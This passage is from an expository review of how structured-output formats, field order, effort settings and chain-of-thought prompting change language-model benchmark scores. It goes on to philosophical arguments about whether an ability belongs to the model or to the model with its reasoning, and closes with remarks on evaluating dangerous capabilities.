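Tam and colleagues concluded that format restrictions significantly reduce reasoning ability, and that stricter ones generally reduce it more. They ruled out unreadable replies as the main cause. For example, only 0.13% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON replies on GSM8K were unreadable. This argument is weaker for Claude 3 Haiku. About 60% of its JSON replies were unreadable, and its GSM8K score fell from 86.5% to 23.4%. Haiku scored 87% when the prompt asked for JSON without specifying the fields.

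The near-zero scores on Last Letter have a simpler explanation. Tam and colleagues found that every GPT-3.5 Turbo reply in JSON mode put the answer field before the reasoning field. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step, but the model answered without reasoning first.

Formats did little harm on tasks that only required choosing a category, and sometimes helped. Gemini's accuracy at picking a diagnosis from 49 diseases rose from 41.6% in ordinary text to 84.9% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that the format prevented errors by narrowing the possible answers.

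In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt replied on behalf of .txt, a company that works on structured generation, which forces a model's output into a set format. He objected that the prompts differed in more than format. The text prompt for Last Letter described the form of the reply in detail. One of the JSON-mode prompts required Llama 3 8B to use "the tool", but didn't explain what the tool was, mention JSON or list the fields.

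Kurt then wrote a JSON prompt with a full worked example and the reasoning field first. Llama 3 8B scored 77% on Last Letter when software enforced the format and 73% with the same prompt and no enforcement. The scores with and without enforcement were 78% and 77% on GSM8K, and 44% and 41% on a task about tracking shuffled objects. Kurt concluded that structured generation improves performance, but the evidence for that is weak. The Last Letter test has 150 questions, so a four-point lead is six answers, and his company has a commercial interest in the result. His rerun is much stronger evidence for a narrower claim, that the model that had scored 7.6% in JSON mode could do the task in JSON when the prompt explained what to write and let it reason before answering.

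### When the answer field comes first

Kurt changed several things at once, but *Structured outputs* (Castillo, 2024) changed only the order of the fields. GPT-4o answered a set of reasoning questions three times in each of two JSON formats, both with a "reasoning" field and an "answer" field. It got 46.7% right with the reasoning first and 33.3% with the answer first. The margins of error overlap, but a paired comparison of the same questions makes chance an unlikely explanation.

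A tester may not know that the order has changed. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs* (2024), Castillo found that Google's software library for Gemini sorted fields alphabetically, which put "answer" ahead of "reasoning" whatever order the developer had chosen. In a follow-up test, all 100 randomly generated formats came back in alphabetical order. Castillo renamed the answer field "solution", which sorts after "reasoning". With that change and better prompts, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 81.3% on Last Letter in an enforced format, compared with the 0.7% reported by Tam and colleagues.

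The new prompts explain some of the improvement, since they also raised the score in ordinary text from 65.5% to 82.7%. But they can't account for most of it, and a field name contains no information about the puzzle. On shuffled objects, Gemini still scored lower in the enforced format (86.2%) than in text (97.2%). According to Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*, the service now keeps fields in the developer's order for Gemini 2.5 and later models.

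The order matters because an ordinary language model writes from left to right and can't revise an answer after working out the reasons for it. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Thinking Out of Order* with LLaDA, a diffusion language model that doesn't have to write in that order. LLaDA starts with a blank reply of fixed length and fills it in over many rounds, keeping the tokens it is most confident about and redoing the rest. When the prompt asked for the answer before the reasoning, LLaDA lost at most 14% of its accuracy in relative terms, while Qwen2.5-7B, which writes from left to right, lost up to 67%.

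LLaDA's answer came at the top of the reply, but the model often filled it in late. On problems of the form (X + Y) × Z, it did so after 63 of 256 rounds on average, compared with 12 when Yu and colleagues made it work from left to right. Another diffusion model, Dream, lost much more than LLaDA. Its developers had built it from the weights of an ordinary left-to-right model, and Yu and colleagues suspect that it inherited a dependence on order.

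### The cost of a format when reasoning comes first

Even with the fields in a sensible order, a format may interfere with reasoning in two ways. Asking for the format gives the model a second task, and enforcing it blocks tokens the model would otherwise have chosen. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated these effects by using the same prompts with and without enforcement.

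The study tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic problems in four formats, for a total of 72 combinations. The format had a statistically significant effect in 39 of these, and in 36 of them asking for the format was enough to produce the effect. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.6. The models recovered most of the lost accuracy when they could reason first, either in a thinking stage or in a separate reply that they then reformatted.

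Structured output need not lower a model's scores. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano did slightly better on average when the prompt requested a format. But GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score fell by 59 points when the software forced it to write XML, and by less than three when the prompt only requested it.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, reports a large loss for one of the same models. The test used the hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics and a JSON format with fields for understanding the problem, the known values, the approach and each checked step. Since such a prompt is much longer than "think step by step", Fan added a control that asked for all the same parts in ordinary prose. These are the scores, in per cent:

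| Model | Short prompt, prose | Detailed prompt, prose | Detailed prompt, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Fan argues that writing valid JSON competes with reasoning, so a format harms only models near their limits. The two Claude models don't fit this explanation well. They score almost the same in prose, so those scores don't show that Haiku has less capacity to spare. Fan also found that Haiku's loss came largely from replies that ran out of tokens, which may be why Lee and colleagues saw no loss for Haiku on a broader set of problems.

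GPT-4o-mini is the better example because its loss remained when Fan quadrupled the token budget and no reply was cut short. In a separate run, it scored 37.4% when it reasoned inside the JSON and 56.7% when it reasoned in prose first and then converted the result to JSON. The second score is close to the 59.6% it reached in prose alone. Fan also reports a small loss on AIME problems for a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, which fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, a difference of seven answers out of 133.

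The largest loss came from forced function calling, in which the model must reply with the inputs for another piece of software. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 60% to 10%. Its replies gave the inputs with no reasoning before them, and their median length fell from 752 tokens to 328. When function calling was optional, the model used it on only 8 of 100 problems and scored 57%. This result closely fits the configuration reading, because making function calling optional restored most of the lost score without any added encouragement to reason.

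### One question in two wordings

Effort settings allow a cleaner comparison, because the tester can vary them without changing the prompt. Jiang and Zhai (2026) did this with GPT-5.4 in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Each of their problems describes a line of 4 to 1,024 people in shuffled sentences that compare neighbours, such as "Amy is in front of Bob". The model must say whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other, and the prompt allows only "yes" or "no".

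With effort set to "none", GPT-5.4 got 77.1% of the questions right. At low effort it got 97.7%. The instruction to reply with one word was the same in both conditions, but at low effort the model used about 1,000 reasoning tokens before replying. A tester who looked only at the prompt and the one-word replies could not tell the two conditions apart.

Jiang and Zhai also asked each question in a second, equivalent wording. They turned some of the sentences around, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" became "Bob is behind Amy", and shuffled them again. The correct answer stayed the same. For each pair of wordings, let R be the share of cases in which the model gets both right, D the share in which it gets both wrong, and U the share in which it gets exactly one right. Then:

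R + D + U = 1

average accuracy = R + U/2

consistency = R + D

When GPT-4.1 answered directly about lines of 1,024 people, R was 56.8%, D was 10.5% and U was 32.7%. Its average accuracy was therefore about 73%, although it got both wordings right only 57% of the time. Consistency alone can also mislead, because a model that always answers "no" is perfectly consistent and wrong half the time.

Jiang and Zhai count a model as competent at a task only if it gives the right answer for every wording and size of the task. A finite test can show that a model fails this standard, but not that it meets it. Some failures have nothing to do with wording. When Jiang and Zhai sent GPT-5-mini an identical prompt twice, it gave the same answer 78.9% of the time, compared with 68.5% for two different wordings. About two thirds of its inconsistency would therefore have appeared without any rewording, because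 the software picks tokens partly at random.

GPT-5.4 did very well on both wordings once it could reason, up to 1,024 people. A separate test with 2,048 people went differently. These are the results, in per cent:

| Effort | Up to 1,024: original | Up to 1,024: equivalent | Up to 1,024: consistency | 2,048: original | 2,048: equivalent | 2,048: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 82.6 | 79.2 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 60.5 |
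| Low | 97.7 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 64.5 | 53.0 | 82.5 |
| Medium | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 85.0 | 61.5 | 68.5 |
| High | 99.9 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 94.0 | 65.0 | 67.0 |

With 2,048 people, low effort was less accurate than no reasoning on both wordings. It was more consistent, but only because the model gave the same reply to nearly everything. Jiang and Zhai correct consistency for chance, using a scale where 0 is the consistency that a model's overall preference for "yes" or "no" alone would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Low effort scores 0.05. By their formula, about nine in ten of the model's answers must have been the same word.

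High effort raised accuracy on the original wording to 94% but left it at 65% on the equivalent wording, where no effort level beat "none". With high effort, the model answered five fewer of the 200 equivalently worded questions correctly than with "none", which could easily be chance, but with low effort it answered 29 fewer.

None of the replies was cut short, so a length limit doesn't explain these failures. At low effort, the model may have stopped reasoning too early on the equivalent wording, since it used 910 tokens on average compared with 3,623 for the original. But at high effort, it used slightly more tokens on the equivalent wording than on the original and still did far worse.

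The failures also don't show that the model can't follow a long chain of comparisons. The two people in the question stand at the ends of the line, so each appears in only one comparison, and finding either comparison is enough to answer. Jiang and Zhai also used a different rule to rewrite the sentences for 2,048 people, so the drop between 1,024 and 2,048 may come from the rewriting rather than the length. The comparison between effort levels is sound because every level received the same prompts.

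### Where reasoning helps and where it does harm

GPT-5.4's results at 2,048 people come from one model and one puzzle. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought prompts and direct answers, from 110 papers at three conferences. The average gain from a chain of thought was 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking objects), 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without.

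Their own tests of 14 models on 20 sets of questions showed the same pattern. Reasoning raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K, but by little or nothing on questions about common sense, language or reading comprehension. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's reply. This fits Kurtulush's finding that forbidding written reasoning hurt performance far more on GSM8K than on MMLU.

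Sprague and colleagues also split symbolic problems into planning, such as turning a word problem into equations, and execution, such as solving them. Written steps helped mainly with execution, and a conventional solver given the model's equations did better still. Pairing a model with a solver may therefore produce more right answers than a long chain of thought, but the combined score no longer measures what the model can do alone.

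The survey is limited because its models lacked the training that produces today's reasoning models, and because an average near zero can hide large gains on some questions and large losses on others. Jiang and Zhai mention a 2025 finding by Chung and colleagues that GPT-3.5 scored higher on two logic benchmarks when the prompt told it to avoid logical reasoning. They take this as a sign that such benchmarks reward other strategies, which would make the higher score a poor measure of logic.

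Later work on reasoning models found both gains and losses within a single field. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended thinking helped with questions about what people mean in a social situation, where the literal interpretation is wrong. It hurt on some questions about everyday physics and on some that depend on exactly what a phrase covers. The model's first answer to these was sometimes right, and further thinking could lead it to abandon that answer.

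*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what other people believe or intend. Models failed more often when they reasoned longer. This alone proves little, because harder questions tend to produce both longer reasoning and more failures. But limiting thinking tokens reduced the failures, which is much better evidence that the extra reasoning was causing some of them. Models also tended to start from the answer options and look for a way to justify one. They did better when they had to reach a conclusion before matching it to the options.

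Reasoning can also stop a model from acting. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which a model failed with thinking on and succeeded with it off. In one, the model did a calculation in its reasoning and got it wrong, while the version without thinking ran code. In another, the model concluded that it couldn't access an online document and never tried to open it. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often thinking causes such failures.

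The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* reports that several studies found accuracy first rises with reasoning length and then falls. One explanation, which *The Deterministic Horizon* attributes to Wu and colleagues, is that errors accumulate. Splitting a problem into smaller steps makes each one easier but adds more chances to go wrong. If a model needs ten steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, it will get all ten right about 90% of the time. If it needs 40 easier steps and gets each one right 99.5% of the time, it will get them all right only about 82% of the time. A more capable model can take larger steps safely, so its best length is shorter. *The Deterministic Horizon* proposes a different cause, a limit on the model's attention as the text grows. Under either explanation, a higher effort setting can take a model past its best length.

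### Running both conditions

A direct-answer score is a lower bound on what a model can do, as Wei and colleagues said of the standard prompt. The score with reasoning is not a safe upper bound, because GPT-5.4 scored 53% at low effort and 67.5% with effort set to none. To find out what a model can do, a tester has to run it both with and without reasoning, preferably at more than one effort level.

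Both conditions should use the same questions, and the tester should compare the results question by question. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 right either way. It might solve the same 70 each time, or it might solve 20 only with reasoning and another 20 only without. In the second case it can solve 90 questions in at least one condition, but it wouldn't score 90% in use unless there were a way to decide when it should reason. Some of these differences will be random, and the tester can estimate how many by running each condition twice.

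*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* describes models that kept reasoning after being told to answer directly, which is another reason to count tokens in the condition without reasoning. In the condition with reasoning, the tester should check that the reasoning comes before the answer and has enough tokens to finish.

The configuration reading has so far covered only instructions that block reasoning. It extends naturally to instructions that demand harmful reasoning, since changing the instruction removes the failure in both cases. With that extension, the possible outcomes support these readings:

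| Without reasoning | With reasoning | Reading supported |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | The narrower inability reading, or the configuration reading if a format or setting had blocked the reasoning |
| Fails | Fails, with enough room and the answer last | The inability reading, for the prompts tried |
| Succeeds | Fails | The configuration reading, with the demand for reasoning as the cause |
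| Succeeds | Succeeds | None, since there is no failure to explain |
| Fails | Fails when free to reason but succeeds when told to | The default reading |

When a model fails both with and without reasoning, the result is the easiest to misread, because something else may still be hindering the model when it reasons. GPT-4o-mini solved only 34% of Fan's problems in JSON, even though the format had fields for its reasoning, and a larger budget didn't help. It solved 62% in prose. Without that second score, the JSON failures would have looked like inability.

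## Whether the ability belongs to the model or to the model with its reasoning

When GPT-4o-mini solves a problem in prose but not in JSON, most people would readily say that it can solve the problem and that the format got in the way. The case is harder when a model solves a problem only if it is allowed to reason, because the written steps help produce the answer. Whether we credit the model with its score with reasoning or only with its direct-answer score, we need to justify counting or not counting those steps as the model's own. Philosophers were arguing about what it takes to be able to do something long before language models existed, and some have now extended those arguments to the models.

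### Succeeding when the model tries

According to the conditional analysis of ability, a person can do something if she would do it if she tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) finds the idea in David Hume and describes two well-known kinds of counterexample. In one, from Keith Lehrer, a person has a pathological aversion to small red sweets. She would succeed in taking one if she chose to, but she can't choose to, so the analysis wrongly implies that she can take one. In the other, a good golfer tries an easy putt and misses, so the analysis wrongly implies that she was unable to make it.

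Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the analysis to models. On their account, a model can do a task if, under at least one set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds when its output is best explained as an attempt at the task. One miss no longer counts against the golfer, since she is reliable overall. Requiring reliability also excludes lucky successes. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every token at random. It would eventually produce any given answer, but hardly any claim about its abilities would be true.

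The clause about attempts excludes another kind of accident. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without adding. Harding and Sharadin therefore propose two checks. The output should change when a change to the question affects the sum, such as replacing 23 with 24, and stay the same when only the wording changes, such as asking for "the sum of 23 and 34". The model told to output 57 fails the first check, and a model told to output a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second, even if it happens to reply 57.

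The tester discards the outputs in which the model didn't try and calculates the success rate on the rest. If a model tries on 80 of 100 questions and gets 76 right, it succeeds 95% of the time when it tries. If it tries on only five, a perfect score on those five means little, and Harding and Sharadin advise caution in such cases. They deliberately define trying in a way that doesn't require agency. They assume that current models are not agents, and they point out that people also describe enzymes and particle detectors as able to do things.

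Lee's test with two rearrangements of five objects shows how the account applies:

1. A model can do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries.
2. Room to write steps is a background condition.
3. With room to write steps, Qwen3.8-27B found the right order in 96 of 100 cases.
4. So Qwen3.8-27B can compose two rearrangements, although it was right in only 3 of 100 cases when it answered directly.

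The conclusion is plausible, but the same case is a problem for another of Harding and Sharadin's claims. They distinguish prompts that get a model to try from prompts that help it succeed when it tries, and they put chain-of-thought prompts only in the second group. Most of Qwen's direct answers just repeated the latest rearrangement. Changing the first rearrangement would change the correct order but not such an answer, so the answer would fail the first check. By that test, the model wasn't trying to compose the rearrangements until it wrote out steps. Harding and Sharadin could reply that the checks are only a fallible guide to the best explanation, and that the model was attempting the task but got no further than half of it. Still, the claim that a chain of thought doesn't affect whether a model tries looks too general.

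The default reading, that a model could have reasoned but didn't, raises a different problem because it sounds like a failure to try. When Kojima and colleagues left out "Let's think step by step", the model was probably still trying to answer the problems, and its direct answers would probably have changed if the numbers in the problems had changed. But it wasn't trying to work through them. An account of ability that allows for only one kind of trying can't describe this case.

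Harding and Sharadin mention an amended analysis of ability, from the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues, on which a person can do something if trying some action practically available to her would bring it about. For a model reasoning step by step, writing out the steps would be the action and solving the problem the result. One objection in the encyclopedia is that Mandelkern and colleagues never explain what makes an action practically available to one person and not to another. Harding and Sharadin suggest that for a language model, an action's availability is a matter of the probability the model gives to outputs that count as that action.

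Availability is then a matter of degree, and some of the earlier experiments measured something close to it. Before reinforcement learning, Olmo-3-7B seldom chose its most useful opening, and PaLM 2 Large's correct solution to the glasses problem began with its tenth most probable first token. In both cases the model had a route to the answer that it seldom took, which fits the default reading. We still have to choose how probable a route must be before the model counts as able.

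### Where the model ends

Premise 2 of the argument about Qwen treats room to write as something outside the model. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its weights and architecture, which together compute a function from a list of tokens to a score for each possible next token. The prompt, the tokenizer and the procedure for picking tokens are all background conditions. This invites an argument that the ability to solve problems by reasoning does not belong to the network at all:

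1. One forward pass turns a text into probabilities for the next token, while the generation loop, which runs pass after pass, turns a question into a whole reply.
2. These are different functions, and the loop can solve problems that no single pass can.
3. What a system can do depends on which function it computes.
4. So an ability that appears only with reasoning belongs to the loop and not to the network.

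The theorems on fixed-depth transformers support the second premise, given a standard conjecture. But the same reasoning would imply that no network can write a sentence, since a sentence always takes several tokens, as a long number usually does. Anyone who says a model can write a sentence is already crediting it with what it does in the loop. The loop also works the same way for every task and contributes no knowledge of arithmetic or permutations. The argument does establish that "the network can do this in one pass" and "the model can do this" are separate claims, and that evidence against the first is not by itself evidence against the second.

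Harding and Sharadin say it makes sense to treat a feature as part of a model if testers hold it fixed in every evaluation of that model. They add that very complex surrounding software, such as software that chains many model calls together, may count as a change of architecture and so create a new model.

The rule has odd results for reasoning. Thinking would be part of Claude Fable 5.2, which always has it available, but a background condition for Claude Haiku 5.5, which lets users switch it off. If Anthropic removed the switch, thinking would become part of Haiku even though its weights hadn't changed. The clause about complex software is also too vague to settle whether Wang and Zhou's search, which wrote ten answers and kept the one with the highest confidence, is complex enough to make a new model.

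Harding and Sharadin accept much of this, and they regard the boundary as largely a convention that evaluators should choose for its usefulness. If they are right, no experiment could reveal whether the ability belongs to the model or to the model with its reasoning. Experiments can still establish what the model does with and without its reasoning, and some conventions are much less misleading than others.

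### Forbidding reasoning as a bottleneck

Millière and Rathkopf also credit the model with what it can do by reasoning, but they start from competence. Besides missing competence, they name three causes of failure. A test can make demands unrelated to the competence, one mechanism in the network can interfere with another, or a test can limit how much a model computes before it answers, which they call a test-time computational bottleneck. Their argument about bottlenecks runs roughly as follows:

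1. Competence is the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions.
2. A ban on reasoning limits how much a model can compute, whatever the task.
3. Such a limit is no part of the competence under test.
4. So a failure under the ban is poor evidence that the model lacks the competence.

In Millière and Rathkopf's clearest case, the model doesn't write out any reasoning. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental looped transformer. One test sentence describes someone who puts glow sticks in jars to make small lamps, and then needs larger jars because something was too big. The model has to choose whether that was the jars or the glow sticks. It chose "jars" with few loops and "glow sticks", the correct answer, with more. The weights and the question stayed the same and nobody added any information, so Millière and Rathkopf attribute the error with few loops to the bottleneck.

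The third premise is the doubtful one, because it depends on which competence the tester has in mind. A teacher who sets a test of mental arithmetic forbids paper on purpose. Ideal conditions also need some limit. With enough paper and patience, a person who can follow simple rules could carry out any computer program by hand, but it would be strange to conclude that she can forecast next week's weather. Millière and Rathkopf don't say how much computation ideal conditions should allow.

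Millière and Rathkopf count a task demand as auxiliary if the failure comes from parts of the system that contribute nothing to its normal success. When a model composes a long list of rearrangements in writing, the written steps contribute a great deal to its success, so banning them removes part of the mechanism and does not meet this criterion. Millière and Rathkopf could answer that bottlenecks are a separate category with a separate criterion, but they would then have to supply that criterion.

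Other research on hidden competence avoids this problem, so it can give the bottleneck argument only limited support. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares two ways of testing what a model knows about language. A tester can give the model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and read off the probabilities of "is" and "are", or can ask the model which word should come next. Across six models, reading the probabilities generally worked at least as well as asking. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong reply to such a question doesn't prove that the model lacks the grammatical knowledge.

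Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that demanding tests lower the scores of small and briefly trained models the most. In one of their puzzles, a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. In the demanding version, the model had to write the answer. In the easier version, it only had to assign the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one. Unnecessarily demanding tests can therefore exaggerate the difference in ability between small and large models.

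In the studies by Hu and Levy and by Hu and Frank, the easier test measures the network differently without giving it more computation for the problem, whereas letting it reason does give it more. Both studies show that awkward tests can hide what a network already contains, but a network that succeeds only after writing 1,000 tokens may not have contained the answer beforehand.

### Katzir's objection

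The linguist Roni Katzir, in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2023), denies that language models have hidden competence. He argues that people's performance can differ from their competence because their working memory is limited. Sentences such as "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" are hard to follow, but people who fail at first often succeed when they have more time. Katzir holds that a language model's behaviour, by contrast, directly reflects its competence, so when it fails, its competence is flawed.

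Katzir illustrates this with GPT-3.5 and the sentence "The mouse that the cat that the dog painted taught sang", which means that the dog painted the cat, the cat taught the mouse, and the mouse sang. GPT-3.5 called the sentence grammatical but nonsensical. When Katzir told it to think a bit longer, it apologised and gave the same verdict. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) repeats the claim and says there is no reason to think that more time or working memory would change how current models handle such sentences.

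This is wrong as a general claim about language models. With the same weights and prompt, GPT-5.4 did much better on Jiang and Zhai's shorter problems when its effort setting let it reason. The GPT-3.5 grammar example is weak evidence because the model was told to think longer but did no extra working. Its second reply went straight to the old verdict without first matching nouns to verbs.

There is also evidence against Katzir from a similar area. Millière and Rathkopf recount that Lakretz and colleagues found people better than models at choosing verb forms in nested sentences. Lampinen later noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none of these. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those the people had seen. *Language Models as Models of Language*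 (2024) asks more generally why researchers should excuse people's mistakes as performance errors but treat the same mistakes by models as evidence against their competence.

Part of Katzir's argument still holds. A model's layers limit how much computation it can do in one forward pass, however hard the sentence is. Someone who defines a model's competence as what it can do in one pass can therefore consistently count every failure without written reasoning as a failure of competence. Katzir was asking whether language models are good theories of how people process language. A model that has to write hundreds of tokens to understand a sentence that people understand silently would be a poor theory of how people do it, no matter how capable the model was.

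*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) offers a rule for weighing failures that doesn't depend on settling this dispute. A failure counts against a capacity only if there is no equally good explanation on which the model has the capacity. Their example is models that miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry". The tokenizer may deliver the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model never receives the separate letters, and its mistake is more like one of perception than of thought. When a model fails without reasoning but succeeds with it, the ban on reasoning is such an explanation. When it fails both ways, that explanation is no longer available, but a bad format or too small a reasoning budget might still explain the failure.

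### Paper, snap answers and notebooks

When we talk about people, we handle these cases by using "can" in more than one sense. The encyclopedia describes a trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racquet. She has the general ability to serve because of her training, but lacks the specific ability because she is in no position to serve now. Similarly, a model whose output stops after 32 tokens may have the general ability to solve a problem but lack the specific ability to solve it under that limit. Harding and Sharadin treat safety filters similarly. If a perfect filter blocks every harmful reply, the filtered system can't produce one, but the model inside keeps its general ability to do so.

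The encyclopedia also separates global abilities, which people can use in a wide range of circumstances, from local ones, which need special conditions. A general ability can still be local, and GPT-4o-mini's ability to solve competition problems is fairly local, since asking for JSON output nearly halves its score. A third distinction, between narrow and wide abilities, bears more directly on whether an ability belongs to the model alone. Narrow abilities depend only on a person's internal makeup, while wide abilities also depend on the surroundings. Two copies of the same weights have the same narrow abilities even if one has a budget of 32 tokens and the other 32,000. Whether reasoning is a narrow ability therefore depends on whether the tokens the model writes are part of its surroundings.

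Most people would say that a student who needs paper to multiply two four-digit numbers can multiply them, and also that she can't do it in her head. These statements don't conflict, and neither do Claude Opus 4.5's scores on competition problems with and without reasoning.

But the comparison with paper understates how much a model loses when it can't write. A student without paper can still think for ten minutes, but a transformer that may not write can't simply go on thinking, as Korbak and colleagues point out. Its direct answer is more like a student's snap reply than her mental arithmetic. A study that gives people a minute of silent thought and a model a single pass therefore tests them under unequal conditions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar imbalance in studies where people get instructions and practice trials while models get only the question.

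Some philosophers would go further and count the paper as part of the student's thinking. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) recounts Andy Clark and David Chalmers's 1998 argument that an external resource can be part of a cognitive process. Their example was Otto, a man with a failing memory who writes down what he learns in a notebook. They counted the notebook as part of his memory because it is a constant in his life, its information is directly available, and he automatically accepts what he reads there.

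A chain of thought meets these conditions fairly well. It stays in the text throughout the reply, and the model's attention can reach any part of it, although Kraus and colleagues found that looking things up gets harder as the text grows. Models also rely on it, since accuracy fell when Carlon and colleagues replaced it with reasoning from another question. Reasoning models don't always endorse a step automatically, since they sometimes check it and reverse it, but people do the same with their own thoughts.

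*Memory in the Loop* adds that whether a language agent regularly uses and endorses its memory depends on how the software connects the two. If the agent has to decide to look something up, it may not do so. A chain of thought doesn't depend on such a decision, because the software returns the whole text to the network on every pass.

There is a stronger case for counting a chain of thought as the model's own work than for counting Otto's notebook as his memory. Much of what Otto writes down comes from other people and from the world, so his notebook can contain an address that he could never have worked out. A model writes its notes from the question and its weights. The notes can hold intermediate results, but unless someone else adds text, they cannot contain a fact or a method that the network was unable to produce.

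This does not extend to every aid. *The Library Theorem* (2026) examines a transformer with an indexed file system and interprets the pair as a different cognitive system, whose capacity depends partly on the external store. The paper applies this interpretation only when the model consults the store. If the model ignores the index because it already has an answer, the store contributes nothing.

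Both points help assign credit in the earlier experiments. When models wrote Lua programs for the Tower of Hanoi, a computer would have had to run the programs to produce the moves, so the moves would be the joint work of model and computer. When Lee's separate program tracked the room swaps that a model had listed, the model deserves credit for the list but not for the final rooms. If a model has already settled on an answer before it writes any steps, the success belongs to the forward pass, even though the model also writes a chain of thought. Worked examples in a prompt fall in between, because a person wrote them but the model still has to apply the method to a new problem.

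### Claims that include a budget

Stating the conditions in a claim about ability avoids much of the argument over whether the ability belongs to the model or to the model with its reasoning. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol". For reasoning, the natural form of the claim is "the model can do this task within T reasoning tokens". The claim also needs a problem size and a standard of success.

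Let p(n, T) be the highest success rate that a model reaches on problems of size n, over all the prompts and settings that use at most T reasoning tokens. The model can do the task at size n within T tokens if

p(n, T) ≥ r

where r is the required success rate, such as 90%. A direct-answer claim is the case where T is zero. Carlon and colleagues' results for Qwen3-14B on MMLU-Pro give a simple illustration. If r is 70%, the model met the standard with 2,048 tokens, where it scored 70.8%, but not with 512, where it scored 60.0%. If r is 75%, 2,048 tokens were not enough and 8,192 were. Since the researchers did not try every prompt, their scores are lower bounds on p.

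Claims of this kind remove an apparent contradiction, since a failure with no reasoning tokens is compatible with a success with 12,000. They also match the theory, in which the number of written steps relative to the size of the problem determines what a transformer can solve. They cover cases in which reasoning does harm, too. On one set of questions about 2,048 people, GPT-5.4 did worse at low effort than with no reasoning. Because p takes the best result from any setting within the budget, a larger budget never lowers it, although the user still has to know that the best setting is no reasoning.

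Stating ability relative to a limit of T tokens has several drawbacks. Token counts aren't comparable across models, because tokenizers divide text differently and some models write more tersely than others. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, used more than twice as many tokens for each room swap as GPT-6.2 Sol. Setting T to zero doesn't hold computation constant either, because repeating the problem in the prompt gives a model more tokens to work with, and a looped network may run its layers many times before it writes anything. Failing within the limit also has more than one possible explanation, since a model that fails within 500 tokens may lack the method or may only need 600.

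If the protocol includes every detail of the test, each failure becomes an inability under that protocol, and the difference between competence and performance disappears. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, would lack the ability to join the last letters of words in JSON mode with the answer field first, which is true, but a user learns very little about the model from it. Taking the best result over all prompts, as p does, restores the difference, but then no finite number of tests can prove that a model is unable to do something. A tester can only report that a thorough search found no conditions under which the model succeeded.

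Still, it would be hard to do without such claims, because readers told only that a model "can" do a task will assume different conditions.

### Choosing the claim for the purpose

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that what a result means may depend on the evaluation's aim and on where people will use the system. A company choosing a model for a product needs the success rate at the setting it will use. Someone comparing two models usually wants to know what each can do at its best. Harding and Sharadin argue that giving both the same prompt can be unfair, because the prompt may hold one back more than the other. They would test each model under the conditions that suit it, provided the model is still trying to do the task and not just repeating information from the prompt.

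A test for dangerous capabilities has to take particular care to find the conditions in which the model performs best. Someone who wants to misuse a model can rewrite the prompt, raise the effort setting and try again after a failure. A low score when the model answers without reasoning is therefore no evidence that it is safe. Harding and Sharadin add that how reliably a model must succeed to count as having a capability should depend on the capability, since for some harmful ones, success in a single situation may be cause for concern. A patient attacker might be satisfied with one success in 100 attempts.

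Searching through prompts is slow, and Harding and Sharadin suggest brief further training instead. If a little training brings out an ability, the model probably already had it, and the amount needed could measure how hard the ability is to bring out. The training has to be brief because long reinforcement learning, such as Sun and colleagues used, can give a model an ability it lacked.

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities should also test the model together with other software. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that the capabilities of general-purpose systems are difficult to measure reliably, and mentions software that guides a model to improve its answers step by step. If a model and a search program can design a weapon together, the danger is the same whether the ability belongs to the model or to the pair.

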